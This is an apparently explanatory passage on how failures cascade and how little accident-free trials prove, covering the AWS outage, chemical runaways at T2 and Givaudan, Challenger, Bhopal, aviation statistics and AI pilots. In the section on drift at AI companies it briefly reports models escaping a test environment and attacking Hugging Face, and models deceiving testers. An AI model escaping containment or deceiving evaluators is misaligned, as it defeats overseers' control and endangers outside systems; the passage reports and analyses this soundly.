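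Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 AM, and customers could reach the database again by 2:40. The wider outage lasted until 2:20 PM, almost 12 hours after the repair.

Much of the delay began in the service that starts new virtual servers. Its management program holds a lease, a registration that expires unless renewed, on each physical machine. Renewal requires the database DynamoDB, which was unavailable, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

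Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 AM, after trying several other measures, they limited incoming work and began restarting the management machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM every lease was in place. This part of the outage closely fits the pattern Bronson and colleagues described, because the program's repeated attempts kept it from recovering after the trigger was gone.

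The next problem was partly an ordinary backlog of thousands of delayed network settings. The new servers could not communicate properly until they received these settings. AWS brought some of these servers into use for automatic health checks, which test whether equipment works and remove it from service if it doesn't. The checks wrongly failed healthy equipment, removed it, and then restored it when the next check succeeded. This repeated switching overloaded the checking system, which then took still more capacity out of service. At 9:36 AM engineers turned off the automatic removal, which was meant to protect the service from broken equipment, and the connection errors stopped.

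AWS's support site also failed, locking out legitimate customers, even though it switched to another region as designed. The site could bypass its account system if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not start.

Other parts of the system were less tightly coupled. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, because only changes to them required a valid lease. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could use those copies, though updates to and from Virginia were delayed.

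AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove and to accept less new work when queues are long. It is also adding tests of the recovery process. Before the outage, it had tested the service at large scale, but evidently had not tested how the lease program would recover after losing many leases at once.

### Connections also share reserves

Neighbours can absorb a shock as well as pass it on, so fewer connections are not always safer. The EU energy agency, ACER, reported that connections to France and Morocco helped restore supply after the Iberian blackout (*Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, 2025).

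Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this trade-off in a simple model. Each part of a network can hold a limited load. When a part exceeds its limit, it passes one unit of load to each of its neighbours, which may then do the same. They simulated two networks of 2,000 parts and varied the share of parts linked to the other network.

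When that share rose from almost nothing to about 7.5 percent, the chance that a cascade would hit more than half of one network fell by about 70 percent, because the other network took some of the excess load and usually absorbed it. Above that level, large cascades became more common, because load could return more easily and cascades from the other network could spread across. In this model, adding links within a single network never reduces large cascades, so the benefit comes from access to a partly separate reserve.

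The number of links that is best for one network may be worse for both together. The largest system-wide cascades grew as the researchers added links, mainly because each link also raised the system's capacity and therefore its load. When they redirected existing links between the networks instead, the largest cascades did not grow significantly. This suggests that companies can make a new connection safer by keeping its capacity in reserve, though the economic pressure that Dobson and colleagues describe makes this difficult. The best number of links also differs between unequal networks. In one simulation, the weaker network did best when about 5 percent of parts had an outside link, and the stronger at about 30 percent.

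The exact figures don't apply to real grids, because load in Brummitt and colleagues' model moves like grains of sand rather than following the laws of electricity. The general finding, that a moderate amount of connection can be safer than either extreme, is more likely to hold. Brummitt and colleagues also used the layout of two connected grids in the southeastern United States, and adding links there also reduced the largest cascades within a single grid.

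### Outages that happen together by chance

Failures close together in time may look like a cascade when they aren't one. In November 2026, seven large organisations had technical problems within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) lists Microsoft on 11 November, the US aviation regulator on the 13th, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase on the 16th, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency on the 17th. The regulator's outage stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

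Chance produces more clusters than people tend to expect. Suppose outages of this kind occur independently, at an average of two a week. The probability of seven or more in a given week is about 0.5 percent, but the probability that at least one week in a year has that many is about 21 percent. The rate of two a week is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. Journalists also look harder for outages once a cluster is in the news, so they may report a problem with Marriott's sign-in page that they would not otherwise have covered.

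Some of the outages may still share a cause. AI tools have been finding many security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to make repairs that can themselves break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such a repair. But Microsoft traced its failure to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused it. If hurried repairs caused several of the outages, that would be a common-cause failure, and separating the organisations' networks would not have prevented it. To show a cascade, investigators would have to trace how one organisation's failure disrupted another, as the ENTSO-E panel did second by second for the generators in Spain.

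## What do industrial accident records show?

Investigations of single accidents show how failures spread, but not how often they spread or in which kinds of plant. Researchers have to compare many plants, including those that had no accidents, to find that out. If Perrow is right, complex and tightly coupled plants should have more accidents than simpler ones in the same industry.

### Complexity at American refineries

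Few researchers have tested this prediction. Frederick Wolf did so in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). Perrow gave no method for measuring complexity, so Wolf devised one. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes the version Wolf used in 2000. It treats a refinery as process units, the pipes between them, and the points where they connect and where operators control flow, pressure and temperature. From these, Wolf estimated how many different states the refinery could be in. Ten valves that are each open or shut have 1,024 possible states between them, and twenty have over a million, so nobody can plan for them all.

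Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, looked at where tight coupling comes from. Across 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997, a refinery's resources were associated with how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. If there were no real link, chance would produce an association at least this strong in only about 1 percent of such samples. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself. A refinery that can't afford spare tanks or staff has little slack.

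These results favour Perrow, but other causes would produce the same pattern. A complex refinery is usually also a large one. Suppose each process unit leaks once every ten years. A refinery with 40 units then has four times as many leaks as one with ten, even if no two faults ever interact. To support Perrow's theory, leaks would have to rise faster than the number of units. A refinery short of money may also put off replacing corroded pipes, which can cause leaks without tightening the coupling. Most releases are probably what Perrow calls component failure accidents, so counting them tests his theory only indirectly.

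### Larger chemical plants

A much bigger set of records comes from a US rule that followed the Bhopal disaster and a 1989 explosion in Texas. Facilities that hold more than a threshold amount of any of 140 toxic or flammable chemicals must report their accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) analysed the first ten years of reports. Of the 15,145 facilities that filed in 1999–2000, 7.7 percent reported at least one accident in the previous five years.

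The risk rose steeply with the number of employees and with a hazard score. The score is the number of times a chemical's threshold must be doubled to reach the largest amount on site, added up over all chemicals. A site with one chemical at 32 times its threshold scores 5, as does a site with five chemicals at twice theirs.

| Facility | Chance of at least one reported accident in five years |
|---|---|
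| Fewer than 10 employees | under 3% |
| About 1,000 employees | nearly 30% |
| Hazard score under 5 | under 4% |
| Hazard score of 50 to 150 | about 40% |
| Hazard score of 300 to 400 | close to 100% |

The score partly measures complexity. A plant with a single chemical would have to hold about a quadrillion times the threshold to score 50, so any plant with that score handles many chemicals. The data can't separate the effect of having more chemicals from the effect of having more of each.

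Larger plants therefore have more accidents per plant, but not necessarily more per worker or per tonne of product. If a hundred plants with nine workers each have a risk of just under 3 percent, two or three of them would have an accident within five years. A single plant with 1,000 workers has a 30 percent chance of having at least one in the same period, so it looks several times safer per worker. But staff numbers are only a rough guide to output, since an automated plant can produce a lot with few people. A company deciding where to make a fixed amount of chlorine should compare accidents per tonne, while a family living beside the plant cares about accidents per plant and how bad they could be.

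Plants under the strictest federal process safety rules had a much higher accident risk than other plants, and size and hazard explained only about half of the difference. This is weak evidence against the rules, because regulators apply them to the plants they consider most dangerous.

### What the counts leave out

Kleindorfer and colleagues also followed 10,446 facilities that filed both in 1999–2000 and in 2004–2005. Their reported accident rate fell significantly, although they held more hazardous chemicals than before. Nearly all of the fall was in accidents that injured employees or contractors, and accidents that did harm outside the plant did not become rarer.

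Plants may have protected their workers better, for instance by moving them into control rooms away from the equipment. They may also have become stricter about what they counted as a reportable injury, which the researchers think explains at least part of the fall. The flat off-site figure is probably more reliable, because a company can more easily leave out a worker's minor injury than a gas cloud that forced a town to evacuate.

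Reporting thresholds also make countries hard to compare. The United States required a report if an accident caused even one injury that needed medical treatment. The European Union required one only if an accident put six people in hospital for at least a day or had another serious consequence. American plants reported about ten times as many accidents as European plants, but there were nearly five times as many American plants, so the rate per plant was only about twice as high. The lower American threshold could easily account for that difference.

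Severe accidents are too rare to reveal a trend. Worker deaths rose from 32 in the first reporting period to 44 in the second, but 15 of the 44 died in a single explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. The number of people who needed medical treatment without a hospital stay fell from 6,057 to 898, mostly because 4,624 people were treated after one chemical leak in Louisiana during the first period.

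Accident reports often reveal little about organisational causes either. Wood (2018), in *Analysing accidents and lessons learned*, reviewed 108 European reports from 2011 to 2017. Nearly 60 percent examined how the site managed safety as well as technical faults, but only 18 reports drew lessons about the wider organisation, such as its leadership or a change of owner. Finnish investigators, who used a template that included organisational factors, found the most. Elsewhere, reports may omit such causes only because nobody looked for them.

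### Aviation

Commercial aviation is the strongest counter-example to the idea that growth makes a hazardous system less safe. Perrow listed aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems. According to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), Western-built jets made 1.8 million flights in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025. The fatal accident rate fell from above 35 per million departures in 1959 to below five in 1969, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three fatal accidents among 33.1 million departures in 2025, or 0.09 per million.

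The number of fatal accidents roughly halved between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, even though departures rose by 22 percent, because the fatal accident rate fell by 60 percent.

Both manufacturers' figures for 2025 exclude that year's worst crash because investigators have not yet established its cause. Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed shortly after take-off in June and killed 260 people, 241 of them on board. Including it would raise Boeing's count of fatal accidents over the last ten years from 31 to 32, but would increase the number of deaths on board by more than a fifth. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes the crash, along with accidents to propeller aircraft. It counts eight fatal accidents in 2025 and still finds a long-term improvement, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

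Part of the explanation is that flights are largely separate, so a crash in Lima doesn't endanger an aircraft over Oslo. Twentyfold growth in aviation therefore mostly meant twenty times as many flights, without a matching increase in the ways one flight could endanger another. Where flights share crowded airspace, such as near an airport, controllers keep them apart.

That can't be the whole explanation, because individual aircraft also became safer as they became more complex. Newer jets are *fly-by-wire*, which means that computers relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and can block those that would cause a stall. Over the last ten years, Airbus counts 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for these jets and 0.14 for the previous generation. Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, since its aircraft make 79 percent of the flights in the newest group. Richer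 airlines with better airports may also fly newer aircraft. But over the whole record, fatal accidents from loss of control, which fly-by-wire is meant to prevent, were 91 percent rarer in the newest generation than in the one before, while accidents in which an aircraft leaves the runway were only 60 percent rarer. If better airlines were the only cause, the two reductions would probably be more alike.

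Airlines also trained crews to work together and question one another. In 2025, airlines on IATA's audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, although careful airlines may be more likely to join. Perhaps most important, investigators study each serious accident, and a lesson from one aircraft can apply to thousands of the same model. But IATA found that states had completed only 63 percent of the accident reports they owed for 2019–2023, and only 19 percent in Africa.

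Perrow never claimed that normal accidents are frequent, so aviation's record does not refute him. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a past without accidents cannot rule out a future normal accident. But a theory compatible with any accident rate is of little help in predicting how growth will change that rate. Aviation does show that a system can become much safer as it grows, and even as it becomes more complex, at least where failures are visible, flights are mostly independent and someone pays for repairs.

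### Drift towards the boundary

Barriers can also weaken during long periods without an accident. Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation in his 1997 paper *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictures an organisation moving around in a space with three boundaries, which are bankruptcy, more work than its staff can bear, and the limit of safe operation.

Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overwork. Both responses tend to move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation. People notice rising costs and tiredness every day, but they may not know where the safety limit is until they cross it.

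Rasmussen thought that defence in depth made this worse, because removing one barrier has no visible effect while the others still work. Beedle's vessel shows how much the risk can rise unnoticed. With all three barriers in place, operator error causes a burst once in 50,000 years. If one team saves money by no longer maintaining the alarm, a burst happens once in 5,000 years. If a second team saves money by neglecting the pressure controller as well, a burst happens once in 500 years. The plant still has a 98 percent chance of getting through the next decade without one, so neither team is likely to see any harm from its decision. If a third team then neglects the relief valve, a burst happens about every five years.

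Campaigns that urge people to be careful counter the drift toward unsafe work, but the pressures that cause it remain when the campaign ends. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible, so that people know how close they are to it.

### Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and explained why people who drift in this way may not notice. Each departure that does no harm becomes the standard against which they judge the next one. She called this process the *normalisation of deviance*.

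Each of the shuttle's booster rockets was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. Tests suggested that a ring with even deeper damage would still seal, so they treated some erosion as acceptable. In January 1985 they found soot that had blown past a primary ring. That April, gas burned through a primary ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the backup. NASA then made the problem a formal constraint on launches, but waived the constraint for each flight that followed.

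Before the Challenger accident, NASA managers reasoned that they had a safety factor of three because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which an O-ring failed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not meant to erode at all. If nobody understood why the damage varied, managers could not be sure that it would stop at a third next time.

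On the evening before the 1986 Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold. The discussion concentrated on flights that had suffered damage, which showed no clear link with temperature because damage had occurred at both 12°C and 24°C. The managers' mistake was to leave out the undamaged flights, which are needed to see the link. Engineers had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 earlier flights. All four flights below 18°C had damage to the rings in the joints between booster segments, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. The forecast for the launch was below freezing, more than 10°C colder than any previous flight.

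According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, pressure to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* on schedule meant that engineers had to show the flight was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Enforcing the rules more strictly might not have prevented this, because NASA had mostly followed its own procedures. Its managers reviewed the damage, recorded their reasons and signed the waivers, but the amount of damage that the procedures allowed had changed.

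### Bhopal, barrier by barrier

In Bhopal, India, drift affected many barriers at once. A pesticide plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide stored about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, in one underground tank. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into the tank and started a reaction that heated the liquid and turned much of it into gas. The relief valve opened and the tank did not burst, but the gas escaped through the vent system and killed thousands of people in the city.

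| Barrier | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the liquid near 0°C to slow any reaction | Switched off months earlier to save money; coolant drained |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction at 11°C | Useless at its original setting, because the uncooled tank was already warmer than that |
| Spare tank | Take liquid from a tank in trouble | Reportedly not empty; operators did not use it |
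| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas | On standby, and far too small for this release |
| Flare | Burn off gas that remained | Out of service, with a corroded section of pipe missing; also too small |
| Water jets | Absorb gas in the open air | Working, but reached about 15 metres, while the gas left a stack about 30 metres high |
| Public siren | Warn the neighbours | Switched off soon after it started; many residents did not know what to do |

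Drift explains the refrigeration, the alarm and the missing pipe well. The plant was losing money, had cut its staff and had stopped producing methyl isocyanate weeks earlier, so safety equipment may have seemed less urgent. The shortage of money and the belief that an idle unit was safe were common causes of these failures.

Drift is a weaker explanation for the failure of the scrubber, the flare and the water jets. They were designed for much smaller releases and would probably have been overwhelmed even in perfect condition. The refrigeration might have given the operators more time, but storing much less of the chemical would have been the surest protection. Low production did not protect against a large disaster, because its size depended on how much was in the tank.

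How the water got in remains disputed. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by an employee, while others blame workers who were washing out nearby pipes without first blocking off the tank. The barriers in the table should have been ready in either case, since they were meant to contain a reaction regardless of its cause.

### The problem of hindsight

Drift is much easier to see after a disaster. Investigators know which fault mattered and can trace it back through years of memos, whereas the people who wrote those memos had hundreds of other faults to worry about. Researchers also seldom investigate organisations that drifted without an accident. If half of all chemical plants have a major barrier out of service on any given day, finding one out of service after a disaster proves little about what caused it. The same selection problem weakens studies of high-reliability organisations, except that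 accident researchers choose only failures.

The objection is weaker where people gave specific warnings in advance. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made *Challenger*'s boosters, wrote to his managers that a failed O-ring joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. A team from Union Carbide inspected the Bhopal plant in 1982 and reported serious hazards. Even these cases have a hindsight problem, because people forget warnings about equipment that turned out to be fine.

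A fairer test would measure drift before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers could record how many barriers at each plant are out of service, how many tests are overdue and how many exceptions managers have granted, and then see whether the plants with the highest counts later have more accidents. Wolf's finding about resources comes closer to this, since Wolf compared refineries with many releases to refineries with few.

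### Does the same drift happen at AI companies?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, published in September 2026, argues that four conditions for drift are present at the leading AI companies. Competition makes safety work look like a delay. Each release without a catastrophe makes the next one seem safer. Safety teams learn things that don't reach the people who decide on releases. And companies largely write, apply and enforce their own safety standards, much as Boeing's employees did much of the official safety analysis for the 737 MAX.

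The paper's evidence is indirect. It contains no new data from inside AI companies and relies on public resignations by safety researchers, the companies' published safety policies, and OpenAI's account of how its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The escape shows that a barrier failed, but not that the company had gradually learned to ignore warnings about it. The paper concedes that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts could come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. This concession is hard to reconcile with its stronger claim that existing safety work offers less protection than it appears to.

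The paper's three historical cases, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, all ended in disaster, so they can't show how often drift does, as the paper acknowledges. It attributes Three Mile Island to operators who had grown used to informal workarounds, while Perrow attributes it to an unforeseeable combination of faults. Both explanations may be right, but because the accident fits both so easily, it is weak evidence for either.

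AI also has no settled standard to deviate from. NASA's engineers began with a clear expectation that the O-rings would not erode. If an AI company releases a model that sometimes deceives its testers, it is harder to say whether the company has deviated, because people disagree about how much deception should have stopped the release.

The paper proposes a way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting. Companies revise their safety policies in public, so researchers could date each revision and compare it with what happened shortly before. Revisions should follow new safety findings and mostly make the rules stricter or more precise if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive if they are drifting. The timing may be hard to interpret, because a rival's new model often brings competitive pressure and new safety findings in the same week.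 It would be easier to judge whether each revision made the rules stricter or more permissive, and researchers could start counting these changes without access to companies' internal records.

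## How much can a small, accident-free trial prove?

A new process has no accident record, so its developers have to decide whether to expand based on a trial, which is usually small and usually ends without an accident. The trial can mislead them because the full-size system behaves differently, or because it behaves the same but fails too rarely for a small trial to include a failure. Chemical reactors are a clear example of how size alone can change behaviour.

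### Heat and size

When a reaction gives off heat, the reactor produces that heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. If engineers make a vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall, its surface grows 100-fold and its volume 1,000-fold, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling area. Maestri, Petrella and Rota (2024), in a paper on moving chemical processes from the laboratory to the plant, likewise state that cooling surface per unit of volume is roughly inversely proportional to the vessel's diameter.

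Too little cooling can lead to *thermal runaway*, in which a reaction produces heat faster than the vessel loses it. The rising temperature speeds up the reaction, which then produces still more heat. HSE's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014) gives the rule of thumb that the rate of heating doubles with every 10°C rise. Cooling increases only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant.

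The table below uses invented figures for a small reactor and one of the same shape with 1,000 times the volume. Both use cooling water at 20°C.

| Temperature | Heat produced (watts per litre) | Heat removed, small vessel | Heat removed, large vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70°C | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 100°C | 40 | 80 | 8 |
| 110°C | 80 | 90 | 9 |
| 120°C | 160 | 100 | 10 |

The reaction stays under control up to about 112°C in the small vessel but runs away above 70°C in the large one. A hundred good batches at 100°C in the small vessel would not have shown a chemist this difference.

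Engineers can work around this problem. A laboratory vessel usually has far more cooling than it needs, so a large one can run safely with less cooling per litre. Engineers can also pump the mixture through an external cooler, or add one ingredient slowly so that operators can stop the heating by stopping the feed. But to choose among these options, they have to know how much heat the mixture can release, including at temperatures it is never supposed to reach.

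### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a 12-person company in Jacksonville, Florida, did not know this about its main product, a petrol additive. Its owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had never worked with reactive processes. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a federal accident investigation report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, describes how they moved from the laboratory to full production.

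In 2000 and 2001 the chemist made about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor and never saw extreme heating. The reactor lost heat so easily that it needed no cooling and sometimes needed extra heat. The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. If the two vessels had the same shape, the larger one had about one twenty-first as much cooling area per litre.

In the first step of the process, molten sodium reacts with one of the other ingredients, as T2 intended. Above about 199°C, sodium also reacts with the solvent, far more violently. The chemist's tests never went above 193°C, so they did not reveal the solvent reaction. When the Board later had the mixture heated in sealed laboratory cells, the solvent reaction raised the temperature at 1,300°C a minute and burst the cells.

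A small test can therefore reveal a runaway reaction if it keeps the heat in and goes beyond the normal temperature range. HSE recommends such tests because trying an unknown reaction in a full-size reactor is unsafe. T2's 110 batches were suited to finding out how much product the recipe would yield, which was largely what the chemist wanted to know.

Three of the first ten full-scale batches, in 2004, heated up unexpectedly, and one ran out of control. T2 added cooling to the first step and kept adjusting the recipe, but didn't stop to find the cause. After batch 11 it told investors that production had started successfully. At batch 42 it raised the batch size by a third, which meant more heat in the same vessel, and there is no record that it studied the effects. By the end of 2007 it was making three batches a week.

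T2's safety barriers were weak. The cooling system depended on single valves and a single water supply, with no backup that operators could use immediately, and T2 ran the system's parts until they broke. The reactor also had a disc designed to burst and release excess pressure, but T2 had sized it for the gas produced in normal operation. According to employees, the disc was set to open at 400 pounds per square inch. The Board found that a disc set at 75 would probably have vented the reactor in time. At 400, a disc of any size would probably have been useless once the solvent reaction began.

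On 19 December 2007, during batch 175, the cooling was insufficient. Investigators could not determine which part of the cooling system had failed. Ten minutes after the operator sent for the owners, the reactor exploded with the force of about 640 kilograms of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32.

Some scale-up failures happen much sooner. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which draws on 90 runaway accidents, describes one at a chemical company in Georgia, where the first production batch of a new product had a runaway reaction and released toxic gas. T2 ran 174 batches without an explosion, which made its process look proven.

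### The Givaudan explosion

More experience would not necessarily have helped. Givaudan's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, made caramel colouring by heating sugar with other ingredients, and had made one variety, Product 484, since at least 2012. On 12 November 2024, a 2,500-gallon reactor exploded during a batch of Product 484 and killed two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes in *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) that the ingredients were normal and operators had followed their usual practice.

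Hot sugar breaks down and gives off heat and carbon dioxide. In the Board's tests of the mixture, the main heat-producing reaction began at 117°C, well below the plant's normal setting of 149°C. Ordinary batches stayed under control partly because water vapour escaped through a vent and carried heat away.

That afternoon the vent valve stuck shut, for reasons the Board could not determine. Steam kept heating the reactor for about eight minutes before the controls switched to cooling water, which could not keep up. The emergency relief system then opened as designed, but it had only about a quarter of the capacity needed to prevent a rupture. Eighteen minutes after the vent closed, the reactor burst at more than three times its maximum working pressure.

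Givaudan bought D.D. Williamson, the company that owned the plant, in December 2021. Years earlier, D.D. Williamson had come close to discovering the danger. After a fatal explosion at the plant in 2003, a hazard study led the company to test the ingredients of Product 034, which it considered its most hazardous product. The 2012 test showed a sharp rise in temperature and pressure. The company fitted larger relief valves to the two reactors that made that product, but never tested its other products or asked which ingredient was responsible. When it added two reactors in 2021, it copied the relief system of an older reactor that still had a small valve.

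Years of good batches were sound evidence that Product 484 was safe to make while the vent worked, but almost no evidence about the relief system. A barrier is tested only when it is needed. Batches made with an open vent didn't need the relief system, so those years probably included no test of it.

### What a clean record can rule out

Even if a trial reproduces full-scale conditions exactly, its size limits what it can show. If each of n independent trials has a chance p of failure, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally ask how large p could be before this chance drops to 5 percent:

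(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This value of p is the *95 percent upper bound* on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty trials of that size would end without a failure. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
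|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Even a test of a million uses would miss a one-in-a-million fault 37 percent of the time.

T2's history illustrates both the bound and its main weakness. The 110 laboratory batches without a runaway give an upper bound of 2.7 percent on the chance of a runaway per batch. If that bound had applied to the production reactor, the chance of unexpected heating in three or more of the first ten batches, as happened, would have been about one in 500. More likely, the bound did not apply because the large reactor was a different system, and T2 had enough evidence to see this by batch 10.

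T2 made 133 batches at the full, increased size before the one that exploded, which puts an upper bound of about 2.3 percent on the chance of an explosion per batch. At three batches a week, even that accident-free record could not rule out three explosions a year.

### The Utah prescribing pilot

The same arithmetic applies when medical regulators let an AI system work with less supervision. In October 2026, a Utah pilot began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks only a weekly sample.

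If the first 100 prescriptions were all correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3 percent. At that rate, 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a doctor looked at it. After 500 correct prescriptions, the bound would be six errors per 1,000 patients. The pilot would need about 30,000 patients without an error to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

The risk to unusual patients is harder to limit. If a standard treatment is unsafe for one patient in 200, there is a 61 percent chance that the first 100 patients include no such patient. The AI might mishandle every patient of this kind and still have a perfect record when supervision loosens. Reviewers can also miss an error, especially if they have come to expect none.

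These figures don't make the pilot reckless. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so most mistakes should do limited harm, and doctors make mistakes too. The short list is probably a better safeguard than the first 100 approvals, because it limits the damage from errors nobody has seen yet. For the same reason, a good record with acne creams would not justify giving the AI a longer list of stronger drugs.

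### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a small, accident-free trial could show. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it still allows about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure for each critical system, and each aircraft has many.

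Engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to show, by the 3/n rule, that a system fails at most once per billion hours. With one copy of the system, that would take about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

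Testing faster than real time helps with some systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to about 16 months. But a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers have no idle time to skip. They also have to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

Engineers can also fix each fault they find and project the improvement forward, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the gains soon diminish. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later repairs remove rarer ones and improve reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about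 once in 5,000 years of operation.

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of projection to a program from an earlier experiment. The program's chance of failing on a given input had fallen from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over the first six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

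Building several moderately reliable programs and multiplying their failure rates doesn't avoid the problem either. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently. The programs written by Knight and Leveson's students did not, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates.

Engineers may still be able to build systems that reliable. Modern airliners have so few fatal accidents that some of their critical systems probably come close. But engineers can prove this directly only after the aircraft have flown a very large number of hours with passengers on board.

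### Evidence from before the trial

Engineers usually know something about a system before a trial begins. They may have analysed the design, tested its parts or run similar systems for years, and this *prior evidence* can make a short trial much more informative.

Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a device has no design fault and fails once in 100,000 uses, but allow a 10 percent chance that it has a fault and fails once in 100. They then try it 300 times without a failure. A faulty device would pass this trial only about 5 percent of the time, so the probability of a fault falls from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. The expected failure rate, averaged over both possibilities, is now about one in 16,000. The trial alone would give only an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate.

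Most of this reassurance depends on the assumption that a sound device fails once in 100,000 uses, which the trial hardly tests. If the true rate were one in 5,000, about 94 percent of such trials would still end without a failure. A trial this small can reveal a large error in the prior evidence, but not a small one that matters over millions of uses.

Prior evidence also has to address what could go wrong. T2's owners worked from patents of the 1950s and 1960s, which explained how to make the additive but not its dangers. A measurement of how the hot mixture behaved would have been better evidence about safety than another hundred successful batches. The 2012 test in Louisville did provide this kind of evidence, but D.D. Williamson did not apply it to the sugar in its other products.

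Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining several kinds of evidence can justify more confidence than testing alone, but not enough for the most demanding targets. They also stress that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in. When they wrote, nobody had a way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. This problem remains even for a company with enormous experience, as Waymo has with driverless cars.

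### Waymo's miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The US traffic death rate at the time was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is the 3/n rule applied to miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

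*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo accumulated those miles by carrying paying passengers, with more than half a million rides a week by November, rather than by running a test fleet for a decade. Most of the evidence about the cars' safety therefore came from exposing the public to whatever risk the cars posed.

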